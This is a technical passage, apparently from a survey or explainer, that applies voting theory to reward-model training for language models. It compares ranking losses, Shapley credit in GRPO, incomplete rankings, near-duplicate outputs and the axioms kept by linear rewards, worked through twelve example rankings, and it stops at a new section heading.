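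Longer rankings didn't reliably help either. A third reward model learned from four separate pairs per round, compared with the 40 pairs in each round of five-image rankings. This model reached 89 per cent on the drawer task, 39 on the door and 38 on the button.

Because a single model ranked the images, the experiment mainly tests how efficiently a model trained with each loss learns from one judge. It provides little evidence about how the losses resolve disagreement between judges. Katkuri and colleagues cite theoretical results that favour Plackett–Luce for its statistical efficiency and its robustness when preferences are almost certain. But one paper they cite, by Lee, Yi and Oh, finds that splitting the rankings works better in practice and needs less computation.

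In the twelve rankings, the fitted rewards of the best and worst outputs differ by 0.77 under both losses. The losses differ only in where they place the outputs in between. This doesn't support one reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for recommending the Plackett–Luce loss, which is that it teaches the model that first place deserves a much higher reward than last place.

The guide says that a ranking typically covers four to eight outputs, and it recommends filtering for quality by requiring a kappa above 0.6 between annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Two annotators chosen at random from the twelve agree on 54 per cent of pairs, which gives a kappa of about 0.08 if chance agreement is 50 per cent. The filter would therefore discard this profile, although the choice of loss matters most for this kind of disagreement.

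### Losses designed to follow other voting rules

An and colleagues want developers to choose the voting rule deliberately. They propose pairwise losses meant to imitate Kemeny's rule and Copeland's rule, both of which always elect a Condorcet winner if one exists. Copeland's rule counts how many head-to-head contests an alternative wins, regardless of the margin.

An and colleagues' Soft Kemeny loss for a preference of x over y is σ((r(y) − r(x))/τ), where τ is a positive constant. When τ is small, the loss is close to 1 if the rewards contradict the preference and close to 0 if they agree with it, so the total loss approximates the number of disagreements. They prove that the order of the rewards that minimize this total approaches a Kemeny ranking as τ shrinks, if the reward model can represent one.

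With unrestricted rewards, generally no finite rewards minimize this loss. The loss equals the average number of disagreements for rankings drawn from a Plackett–Luce model with rewards r/τ. This average can't fall below Kemeny's minimum, but it can keep getting closer as the rewards grow, so their size must be limited.

The Soft Copeland loss is

−s(Δ) + (λ/2) Δ², where Δ = r(x) − r(y),

for a preference of x over y. The function s has an S shape, and the second term keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues prove that on a single pair the loss follows the majority. They also prove that for fixed rewards, a score computed from s approaches a count of the contests that each output wins according to those rewards. Neither result establishes that rewards trained on a whole profile follow Copeland's rule.

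Over a profile, the average loss on a pair contains s(Δ) multiplied by the majority's margin, so large majorities count for more, whereas Copeland's rule ignores their size. If λ is large, the rewards stay near zero, where s is nearly linear, and the rewards that minimise the loss are in Borda order. If λ is very small and s is close to a step from −1 to 1, minimising the loss means maximising agreement with the annotators over all pairs, which is Kemeny's rule.

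On the twelve rankings, Copeland's rule ties b and c, with two wins each. Kemeny's rule ties two rankings, a b c d and b c d a, which each agree with 45 of the 72 pairwise preferences. Output a is first in one and last in the other, so a loss that approximates Kemeny's rule could give it the highest or the lowest reward. But if all rewards start equal, the first gradient step on any smooth pairwise loss that favours the preferred output puts the rewards in Borda order, so even such a loss starts by raising b's reward most.

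An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. Soft Copeland usually chose Copeland's winner when the majorities were stable. If there is a Condorcet winner, this result doesn't distinguish soft Copeland from Kemeny's rule, since Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both choose that winner. Soft Kemeny came closer to Kemeny's ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did, and always chose the Condorcet winner when groups with different preferences were mixed.

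They also report that rankings learned with the Bradley–Terry loss stayed far from Kemeny's in all their settings, including those where a consistent set of utilities generated the preferences. Borda can't explain the gap in those settings. If the probability of preferring x to y increases with the difference between their utilities, then with enough data Borda and Kemeny both rank the alternatives by utility. Sampling noise or incomplete training seems a more likely cause.

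### Dividing one reward among several candidates

Semivalues also appear in training when a language model offers several suggestions in one response. A user who wants a film to watch may need only one good suggestion, so the response receives the reward of its best suggestion. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides this reward among the suggestions according to their Shapley values in the best-member game, with measured rewards in place of values for ranks.

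The method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. When a response contains several candidates, standard GRPO gives them all the same reward, so a good candidate raises the reward for poor ones.

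Suppose there are K candidates with rewards R_1 ≥ R_2 ≥ ... ≥ R_K, and let R_(K+1) = 0. The Shapley value of candidate j is

(R_j − R_(j+1))/j + (R_(j+1) − R_(j+2))/(j+1) + ... + R_K/K.

The formula splits each step in reward equally among the candidates that reach it. For rewards of 5, 4 and 3, all three candidates share the first 3 units, the top two share the next unit, and the best candidate gets the last, so their shares are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Ai and colleagues multiply these shares by K so that their average equals the original reward of 5. The formula takes about K² operations, while the general definition of the Shapley value requires evaluating all 2^K coalitions.

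If the rewards were 4, 3, 2 and 1, the Shapley values would be 25/12, 13/12, 7/12 and 3/12, as in the earlier best-member game. With measured rewards, the division depends on the gaps between the candidates' rewards as well as their order, so it is not positional. Within one response, a candidate with a higher reward never gets a smaller share than one with a lower reward.

A simpler alternative, similar to plurality, gives the whole candidate reward to the best suggestion. Ai and colleagues test both on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

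| Task and measure | Before training | Standard GRPO | Best candidate only | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of papers, score from 0 to 1 | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Code, share of problems solved | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
| Films, with viewing history, rating out of 5 | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without viewing history, rating out of 5 | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

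Shapley values did best on all four tasks, though the margin on summaries is small and the table gives no error ranges. Rewarding only the best candidate did worse than giving every candidate the same reward. One plausible reason is that a good second-best candidate then gets no reward, even though it would have been useful without the first. Ai and colleagues didn't test other semivalues, such as Banzhaf, so the comparison doesn't show that the Shapley value is the best one for this purpose.

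### What the spacing of rewards adds

Rewards fitted fully to the twelve rankings put the outputs in the order b, c, a, d under both the pairwise and Plackett–Luce losses, but the two sets of rewards train different language models. With equal starting probabilities, as in the first section, and β = 5, the pairwise rewards raise b to 68 per cent and lower c to 19 per cent, while the Plackett–Luce rewards raise b to 53 per cent and c to 40 per cent.

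The pairwise loss and the squared error on Borda points give almost the same spacing here because opinions are divided. If all twelve annotators agreed on the ranking a b c d, squared error would give rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Training with the pairwise loss would instead keep widening the gaps between rewards, so their final size would depend on when training stopped and on any penalty for large rewards.

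GRPO removes part of this difference because it subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards and any factor common to them. But the division also removes information about how strongly annotators agree. The average Borda points from the twelve divided annotators become 0 for a, 1.23 for b, 0.31 for c and −1.54 for d. Twelve identical rankings a b c d would give 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The divided annotators' rankings therefore affect the language model's training about as strongly as the unanimous ones.

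*GOPO* (2026) replaces standardised rewards with values based only on each output's rank in the group. The method is meant for tasks without a verifiable answer, where the distances between a reward model's scores may be unreliable. The paper reports consistently higher average rewards during training than with standard GRPO. The drawback is that a narrow lead counts the same as a wide one, so the method suits reward models whose rankings are more reliable than the distances between their scores.

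## When each annotator ranks only a few of the outputs

So far, every annotator has ranked all m outputs. But a language model can write far more responses to a prompt than anyone could put in order, so developers usually show each annotator only a few. If they choose those outputs at random, the result still follows a scoring rule on the complete rankings the annotators would have given. The number shown to each annotator limits which scoring rules are possible.

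### Points within random sets

Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, study the following procedure. Each of n voters ranks a random set of l alternatives out of m, and the alternative in place i of that set gets α_i points. The procedure adds up each alternative's points, divides by the number of voters who ranked it and multiplies by n. They prove that the expected result is the alternative's total under a scoring rule on the complete rankings, with points

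s_k = Σ α_i C(k−1, i−1) C(m−k, l−i) / C(m−1, l−1), summed over i from 1 to l.

The formula comes from counting sets. Suppose a voter would put x in place k among all m alternatives. There are C(m−1, l−1) equally likely sets of size l that contain x. x is in place i of such a set if the set includes i − 1 of the k − 1 alternatives she ranks above x and l − i of the m − k she ranks below it. The product of the two binomial coefficients in the numerator counts these sets, so s_k is the average number of points x gets over the sets that contain it.

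If there are four outputs and each annotator names only the best of a set of three, the output in first place is the best of every set that contains it. The output in second place belongs to three sets and is the best of one, the set without the first-placed output. The outputs in third and fourth place are never the best, because every set that contains either of them also contains a better output. The points are therefore (1, 1/3, 0, 0), whereas plurality on the complete rankings would give (1, 0, 0, 0).

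The difference changes the winner in the twelve rankings. If all twelve annotators judged all four sets, they would choose as follows.

| Set | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| a, b, d | 5 | 4 | | 3 |
| a, c, d | 5 | | 4 | 3 |
| b, c, d | | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 17 | 7 | 9 |

Output a is the most popular choice in every set that contains it, and it wins plurality on the complete rankings by 5 to 4. But b has the higher total, 17 to 15, because the five annotators who put a first choose b when a is missing.

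The chance that an alternative in place k is the best of a random set serves here as the points for place k. In the best-member game, the same number is the gap between the points for places k and k + 1 under the semivalue that counts only coalitions of size l − 1.

For a very large pool of outputs, the chance is close to u^(l−1), where u is the share of the pool that the annotator ranks below the output. When she compares pairs, an output that she prefers to 90 per cent of the pool gets 0.9 points and a median output gets 0.5. When she picks the best of four, the same outputs get 0.73 and 0.125. Larger sets shift the points towards plurality only gradually.

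### Which score vectors small sets can produce

The binomial coefficient C(k−1, i−1) is a polynomial in the place k of degree i − 1, and C(m−k, l−i) is one of degree l − i. Their product has degree l − 1, so the points s_k lie on a polynomial of degree at most l − 1. The l vectors that reward a single place within the set are linearly independent, so their combinations produce every polynomial of degree at most l − 1.

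With pairs, the points lie on a straight line, so the only possible rule is Borda. Plurality gives 1 point to first place and 0 to the other m − 1 places. A nonzero polynomial with m − 1 zeros has degree at least m − 1, so plurality needs sets of size m, which are complete rankings.

A test on the gaps shows what else requires complete rankings. Sets of m − 1 alternatives are enough only if

g_1 − C(m−2, 1) g_2 + C(m−2, 2) g_3 − ... ± g_(m−1) = 0,

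because repeated differences of a polynomial eventually vanish. The k-approval rules have a single nonzero gap, so they all fail. For a geometric rule, where each gap is p times the next one down, the sum is (p − 1)^(m−2) if the last gap is 1. It is zero only for p = 1, which is Borda. Leaving even one alternative out of each annotator's set therefore rules out every other geometric rule.

With four outputs and sets of three, the condition is g_1 + g_3 = 2 g_2. The possible rules run from (3, 1, 0, 0), which rewards the best of three, to (3, 3, 2, 0), which penalises the worst of three, with Borda halfway between them. In the twelve rankings, a wins only if g_1 is larger than 4 g_2 + g_3. Here g_1 is at most 2 g_2, so a cannot win under any scoring of sets of three unless a lower place gets more points than a higher one. Output c can still win. For example, it beats b by 31 to 27 under (3,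 3, 2, 0).

Set size also affects the Plackett–Luce loss. On complete rankings of four outputs, its first training step has gaps of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 and raises c most. On random sets of three, the formula turns the corresponding points into gaps of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the first step raises b most. Two developers with the same annotators, outputs and loss could therefore start training in different directions because one showed annotators four outputs at a time and the other showed three.

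*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) proves that no procedure can recover plurality from small sets, even if it chooses the sets adaptively and has exact data on how the whole population ranks each one. The polynomial rules are the only scoring rules that such a procedure can compute. For any other score vector, no procedure can guarantee a better chance of naming a winner than the 1/m chance of a random guess.

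Their proof constructs profiles that look the same on every small set. A version with twelve annotators, different from the earlier twelve, shows the idea.

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| a b c d | 3 |
| a b d c | 1 |
| b a c d | 2 |
| c b a d | 2 |
| d b a c | 2 |
| c d a b | 1 |
| d c a b | 1 |

Output a has four first places, c and d have three each, and b has two, so a wins plurality. Swapping a and b in every ranking gives b the four first places and makes it the winner. But the swap doesn't change how many annotators support each order of any three outputs. For example, four annotators rank a b c and four rank b a c, both before and after. Someone who saw only rankings of three outputs at a time therefore couldn't tell whether a or b wins plurality.

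### How many annotators random sets need

The theorem describes expected scores, and a small sample can miss them. For non-negative points that never increase within the set, Bentert and Skowron bound the probability that the estimated score of x is wrong by a fraction ε or more. It is at most

2 exp(−ε² l S(x) / (6 m α_1)),

where S(x) is the true total. The bound holds for every alternative and not just for the winner, so it also applies to a full ranking.

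The paper's example uses pairs from 21 candidates and a winner whose Borda score is at least 10 per voter. According to the paper, about 72 thousand voters keep the error below 1 per cent with probability 0.999, but its stated bound requires about 9.6 million. That bound is cautious, and a normal approximation gives roughly 1.1 million.

Few developers need such precision. Suppose a large population holds the running profile's three opinions in the same proportions, 5 to 4 to 3. If 600 annotators each compare one pair and every pair gets 100 comparisons, there is about a 97 per cent chance that b has a higher win rate than c. With 60 annotators, the chance is only about 70 per cent.

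The simulations are more encouraging than the bound. Bentert and Skowron simulated 500 elections for each setting, with 50 candidates, sets of two, five or eight, and between 10 and 1,000 voters. They measured how close the chosen candidate's true score came to the highest true score. For Borda, random pairs from a few hundred voters were usually enough for a good approximation.

They ran the same test on the minimax rule, which scores a candidate by its worst head-to-head result. Minimax also depends only on pairwise counts, but it typically needed about a thousand voters with sets of eight. The difference is plausible because Borda averages a candidate's results over all its rivals, while minimax depends on individual pairs. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, so if a thousand voters each compare one pair, most pairs get at most one comparison, but each candidate appears in about 40 comparisons.

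### Asking for the top few instead

A developer could also ask each annotator for her l favourites in order. These lists show how many annotators rank each output first, in their top two, and so on up to their top l. That is enough to compute exact results for every scoring rule that gives the same score to all places below l, including plurality. If m is at least 2l, random sets can't produce any of these rules, because a polynomial of degree l − 1 can't be constant over l or more places unless it is constant everywhere.

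Top lists are much less reliable for rules that also distinguish the lower places. For 50 candidates and lists of eight, Bentert and Skowron's general formula guarantees a winner with only about 17 per cent of the highest Borda score, and they describe elections in which no method can do better. In the twelve rankings, lists of the top two don't show that c has five third places while a has three third places and four last places. If the developer gives every unlisted output the average of the two remaining Borda scores, a gets 18.5 points and c gets 16.5, although c has the higher Borda score on the full rankings.

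The simulations compared both methods for Borda under four models of preferences. Random sets did significantly better in the two models with more structure. In one, voters and candidates were points on a line and voters preferred nearby candidates. In the other, rankings clustered around three reference rankings. Top lists did better when all rankings were equally likely, and when voters' rankings were random apart from being single-peaked along a common order.

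The result for points on a line makes sense, since a candidate near the middle can be acceptable to almost everyone even if few voters have it among their closest two. Top lists are also more work for annotators, who have to look at all 50 outputs to find their favourites.

### Unequal comparisons

When the outputs each annotator ranks are chosen at random, every pair of outputs appears together equally often on average, but this may not hold in real data. Dividing an output's points by its number of appearances corrects for showing it too often, but not for showing it mostly alongside strong outputs.

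Suppose developers train a reward model on pairs from the twelve rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss, whose rewards follow Borda when all pairs are equally common. Now let them compare a with b W times as often as any other pair. At the minimum, each output's observed wins still equal its predicted wins. If a and b had equal rewards, the predictions for their contests with c and d would be the same, so the two conditions could hold only if

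W (8 − 4) = (9 + 9) − (5 + 5), or W = 2.

For any larger W, a gets a higher reward than b, and at W = 3, a gets the highest reward of all four. The annotators' opinions are the same, and only the choice of questions has changed.

A common source of unequal comparisons is the language model itself, since it produces some outputs more often than others. Suppose it produces output y with probability q(y), and developers compare two independent samples each time. Bradley–Terry training then orders the outputs by their weighted win rates,

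Σ q(y) × (share of annotators who prefer x to y), summed over all y,

with a half for the comparison of x with itself. If the model produces a half of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the rates are 0.50 for a and b, 0.54 for c and 0.46 for d. Output c gets the highest reward because seven of the twelve annotators prefer it to a, the opponent it meets most often.

### Near-duplicate outputs

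Near-copies of an output have the same effect as sampling it more often. If two copies of a are added to the twelve rankings, right next to the original, and annotators are evenly split between any two versions of a, then c now has 33 pairwise votes, b and each version of a have 30, and d has 27. Copies can also hurt the output they resemble. If three copies of b are added instead, each version of b has 40 votes and a comes first with 42, because a beats each added copy 8 to 4.

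Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of an existing candidate doesn't affect the result. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to reward models. They require that, for any chosen tolerance, adding an output close enough to an existing one changes the existing outputs' rewards by no more than that tolerance, and that the two near-copies get nearly equal rewards. They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry fit, with a penalty on large rewards, violates this condition.

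Their remedy gives each output a weight equal to the share of all possible outputs that lie closer to it than to any other output in the data. It then multiplies the loss for each pair by both outputs' weights, and the penalty on each reward by that output's weight. Adding a near-copy mostly reduces the weight of the output it resembles. In their example, the possible outputs fill a square, and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After they add a point close to the third corner, that corner and the new point have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two corners have 0.34 and 0.24. The 0.42 is split very unevenly, 0.025 to 0.395, but that hardly matters if annotators value the two outputs alike.

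The method orders outputs by a weighted win rate, with these weights in place of q(y). Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to near-copies if each annotator's rewards for two outputs differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. This is a strong assumption for text, because two answers to a medical question that differ only in the dose may have very similar numerical representations even though one is correct and the other is dangerous.

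Another test of the weights used answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. On the original data, the usual fit gave the highest average reward to answers about romance. With additional near-copies in the data, it gave the highest average reward to answers about art. The weighted fit gave roughly the same rewards on both datasets.

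One prompt with simulated annotators can show that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that ordinary answers to such a prompt might not fall into groups this distinct. Also, not every developer wants to remove the effect of frequency. If the aim is to improve on what the model usually writes, common outputs can reasonably count more as opponents. That reasoning doesn't apply to copies that got into the data by accident or that someone added to influence the rewards.

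### Adding and removing outputs

Developers may also remove outputs after the annotators have ranked them, for example because a filter flags them as unsafe. If they remove outputs at random, the theorem on random sets still applies: Borda points within random sets of any size lead to Borda on the full set, so on average the removal doesn't favour any output. But removing a particular output can change the order of the rest, as dropping d from the twelve rankings did under Borda.

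In *Scoring Rules over Subsets of Alternatives*, Kamwa and Merlin (2014) calculate how often this happens when one of four alternatives drops out. They assume a very large electorate in which all rankings are equally likely. The table gives probabilities in per cent. The first column averages over the four possible places of the dropped alternative, and the other two average over the cases where the winner stays.

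| Rule for four, then for three | Order of the rest unchanged | Winner still first | Winner now last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, then Borda | 78.0 | 89.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 1/3, 0, 0), then plurality | 66.6 | 83.3 | 2.2 |
| Plurality, then plurality | 58.9 | 78.2 | 3.7 |
| 2-approval, then 2-approval | 47.5 | 69.4 | 7.0 |

The second row uses the points for being the best of three among four. Kamwa and Merlin take this vector from Saari, who derived it in 1996 while looking for four-place vectors under which an alternative that comes first in every set of three never finishes last overall. When the sets of three are scored by plurality, the vector is (1, 1/3, 0, 0). An alternative that comes first in every set of three scores above average in each, and its total is the sum of those scores, so it cannot finish last. In the twelve rankings, a comes first in every set of three and finishes second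 overall.

In the 2015 journal version, Kamwa and Merlin prove that Borda is the rule most likely to keep the order of the remaining three alternatives, whichever place the dropped one held. The order is least likely to be kept when plurality is used on four alternatives and antiplurality on the remaining three, or the reverse. A developer who switches rules after removing an output therefore adds to the risk that the remaining outputs change order.

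Kamwa and Merlin also give a profile of 102 voters in which every scoring rule orders four alternatives a, d, c, b. If last-placed b drops out, every scoring rule reverses the other three to c, d, a. The contest is close, as each alternative starts with between 24 and 27 first places. The probabilities in the table also describe evenly divided electorates, so removing an output should cause fewer reversals among annotators who mostly agree.

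## Which axioms a learned reward function keeps and which it breaks

A reward model also has to score outputs that no annotator has ranked, because a language model in training keeps producing new ones. The reward model can compute rewards for these outputs only from their features. The earlier proofs assumed that the model could give each output any reward. They showed that pairwise training follows Borda and that training with squared error can follow any score vector. When rewards depend on features, the model cannot produce some orderings, and training can reverse even a unanimous preference.

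### Rewards computed from features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. Every output x has a known list of d numbers, its feature vector, and its reward is a weighted sum of them,

r(x) = θ_1 x_1 + θ_2 x_2 + ... + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses the weights θ, which represent the final layer of a reward model. In such a model, a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called features, and the final layer combines them into one number. Ge and colleagues keep the features fixed, although developers often train them too.

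Suppose the four outputs in the twelve rankings have two features each, with a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1), c at (0, 0) and d at (−1, −1). Since c is the average of the other three, its reward is the average of theirs, so it can never come first or last. That leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders, including the annotators' three rankings and the Borda order b, c, a, d.

Even so, Bradley–Terry training on all pairs doesn't produce the Borda order. The fitted rewards are about 0.37 for b, 0.03 for a, 0 for c and −0.40 for d, so a ranks above c, reversing their Borda order. Training an unrestricted reward makes each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The linear reward has only two weights, so training can only match two weighted sums of the wins. It predicts 18.0 wins for c, which has 19, and 18.3 for a, which has 18.

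Training on points has the same problem. The antiplurality totals for a, b, c and d are 8, 9, 12 and 7. If the model can also add a constant, the closest totals these features allow are 9, 10, 9 and 8, so b wins even though antiplurality should elect c. With other features, the same rankings and the same loss could give another order, so no fixed score vector describes linear training.

### How training reverses a unanimous preference

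Ge and colleagues test linear rewards against two axioms, assuming that each annotator's own ranking comes from some linear reward.

- Pareto optimality: if every annotator ranks x above y, x gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences on all pairs fit together into one ranking, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the rewards must produce it.

The twelve rankings test neither axiom, because no pair is unanimous and the majorities form a cycle.

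The main theorem concerns losses that sum ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over the recorded preferences. If ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or convex and nondecreasing, then fitting linear rewards with this loss violates both axioms on some profile. The Bradley–Terry loss, with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^z), meets these conditions, as do the exponential and hinge losses.

The counterexample has six outputs: P, Q, R and a near-copy of each. The table uses one possible choice of distances, with rewards fitted by the Bradley–Terry loss.

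| Output | Features | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 0.93 |
| P′ | (1.9, 1) | 0.89 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 0.51 |
| Q′ | (0.9, 1) | 0.47 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 |
| R′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | −0.04 |

Two annotators rank the outputs, from best to worst, P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R, and a third ranks them R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. All three prefer R′ to R, but R gets the higher reward.

Without the copies, the same two annotators outvote the third on every pair, and the loss is lowest when Q's reward lies halfway between those of P and R. P and Q differ by (1, 0), so the gap between their rewards is θ_1. Q and R differ by (1, 1), so their gap is θ_1 + θ_2. The gaps are equal only if θ_2 is zero, and the best weights are θ_1 ≈ 0.47 and θ_2 = 0.

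Adding the copies makes each comparison between different letters appear four times, which changes nothing essential, and adds three comparisons between an output and its copy. These three have little effect on the total loss, because near-copies get nearly equal rewards whatever the weights are. The weights only move to about 0.42 and 0.09. R′ has slightly less of the first feature than R and slightly more of the second, so it loses more reward from the first than it gains from the second.

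Pairwise majority consistency fails too. Two of the three annotators share a ranking that a linear reward with weights 0.25 and 1 would produce, but the learned reward gives a different ranking.

Unrestricted training can't reverse the preference for R′ over R. If everyone ranks x above y, x gets at least one more Borda point than y from each annotator, so any rewards that follow the Borda order satisfy Pareto optimality. Here R′ has 7 points and R has 4. But Borda ties R′ with Q′ even though two of the three annotators prefer Q′, so unrestricted training still violates pairwise majority consistency.

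Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the reversal to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large difference in reward produces a high loss on the annotators it contradicts, which keeps the weights small. The comparisons that most influence the weights are those between distant outputs or in common directions. R′ and R are close together and differ in an unusual direction, so their comparison has little influence. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that copying a single output is enough to produce the reversal, which reduces the counterexample to four outputs.

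### Majority labels and leximax Copeland

A developer could instead label each pair with the majority's choice and ignore the size of the majority. Ge and colleagues prove that training a linear reward function on these labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But it violates Pareto optimality, as does every linear rule that uses only the majority results.

The proof uses nine outputs with four features. Eight lie one unit from the origin, in the positive and negative direction of each feature. The ninth, z, lies at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5) and wins all its head-to-head contests. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight. One of the other eight has that value as its reward, so z can't come first. For each of those eight, some set of five annotators produces the same majority results and unanimously prefers z to that output. A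 rule that uses only majority results gives the same ranking in all eight cases, so in at least one it reverses a unanimous preference.

Their remedy is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It considers the outputs that a linear reward can put first without reversing a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the most head-to-head wins. It then keeps first place fixed, fills second place in the same way, and continues down the ranking. In the twelve rankings, b and c have two wins each, and a and d have one each. With the features above, c can't come first, so b comes first and c second. A tie-break decides between a and d.

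The method satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an output first if more than half the annotators do, and a winning output stays first if an annotator moves it higher. The method requires solving on the order of m² linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. It can work from the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, without full rankings.

It violates reinforcement, the axiom behind scoring rules. Ge and colleagues describe one electorate of five and another of three that both produce the ranking a b c d e f g. When the two electorates merge, b beats every other alternative and moves ahead of a. A linear version of Kemeny's rule does satisfy reinforcement for whole rankings. It picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements among those that a linear reward can produce. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it can reverse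 a unanimous preference.

### Allowing exceptions to the linear formula

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that leximax Copeland may return nothing if some annotator's ranking doesn't come from a linear reward, because there may then be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous preferences. For example, if three outputs have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in only two orders, from lowest to highest value or the reverse. If every annotator ranks the middle output first, no weight on that feature can match their preferences.

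An October 2026 preprint adds a correction, or slack, to each output's linear reward. A single linear program finds the smallest total slack for which the rewards respect every unanimous preference and, as far as cycles allow, every majority preference. Such a solution always exists. With the slack included, the rewards satisfy both axioms and put a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists.

Slack exists only for outputs in the training data, so a new output is scored by the linear part alone, which can still reverse preferences. A second program therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it gets wrong, by the amount it falls short.

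They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each case, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written. Each trial combined 500 such cases, with each statement represented by 768 features. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the linear part reversed.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | Seconds |
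|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 | 2,979 |
| Least slack | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 | 309 |
| Least slack, with penalty | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 722 |

The large difference on majority pairs arises partly because the programs are designed to satisfy exactly these preferences, while the Bradley–Terry loss also counts the minority's votes. The difference on unanimous pairs is better evidence because those pairs have no minority votes. All the figures describe the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how well the methods rank new outputs.

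Based on the rates in the three columns, all five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. If they had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 6 per cent. Unanimous preferences are common enough, at least in small groups, for Pareto optimality to matter.

### Larger models and balanced comparisons

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters.

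In the polynomial example, one group of annotators cares only about the first feature and a smaller group only about the second. Along each of several parallel lines, outputs with more of the first feature have much less of the second. The reward that best fits these data falls when either feature rises. An output that is slightly better than another on both features therefore gets a lower reward, even though every annotator prefers it.

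The construction needs more outputs as the model grows, from 4 for degree 1 to 112 for degree 10, and it needs 1,683 for a network of width 10. It proves that no fixed model size guarantees Pareto optimality, but not that large models often violate it. A model flexible enough to fit all its training outputs would not reverse a unanimous preference among them, though it could still reverse one among new outputs.

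Changing which outputs are compared works better. In the linear model, an annotator's preference between two outputs depends only on the direction of the difference between their features. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all differences have the same length, and at least two annotators care about different directions. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear training then satisfies Pareto optimality for every pair of outputs, including pairs missing from the data. This holds for any differentiable, convex loss that never decreases, has a lower bound and is rising at zero. They show that if the weights reverse a unanimous preference, turning them towards all the annotators' directions at once lowers the loss for every annotator.

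A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder, since it may require new comparisons and 768 features allow a great many directions. If the directions are evenly covered but the lengths differ, the Bradley–Terry loss can still reverse a unanimous preference, as Hollender and Kraiczy show in an example with two features and two groups of annotators.

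Pairwise majority consistency fails even with perfectly balanced data, but it may not be a desirable axiom. If 51 per cent of annotators want one direction and 49 per cent another, it requires the reward to follow the first group completely. A change of 2 percentage points would switch the reward to the other group.

### What richer features reveal

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how the choice of features affects the fit. Let p be the average probability that annotators prefer one output to another, and let p_φ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model. The amount by which the Bradley–Terry loss exceeds its theoretical minimum is

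E[D(p, p_φ)] + E[D(p_φ, σ(r(x) − r(y)))],

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second probability predicts the first. The first term is the cost of treating different outputs as identical. The second is the cost of fitting the remaining preferences with a single reward, which is positive whenever there is a cycle.

In their example, three outputs with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first output from the third. Together, those two win half their comparisons with the second, so equal rewards fit perfectly and all the error is in the first term. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three outputs, but no reward can fit the cycle. Equal rewards are still the best fit, and all the error is now in the second term.

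The total is about 0.057 per comparison of two different outputs in both cases, so the extra feature changes the type of error but not its size. With enough data and no restriction on how the model turns features into rewards, extra features cannot raise the lowest possible loss, because the model can ignore them. Dong and colleagues often found the lowest loss at an intermediate number of features in experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, so that result must have another cause, such as limited data or restrictions on the rewards. Their lower bound is still a useful warning that better features don't remove disagreement between annotators.

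### One label for each pair

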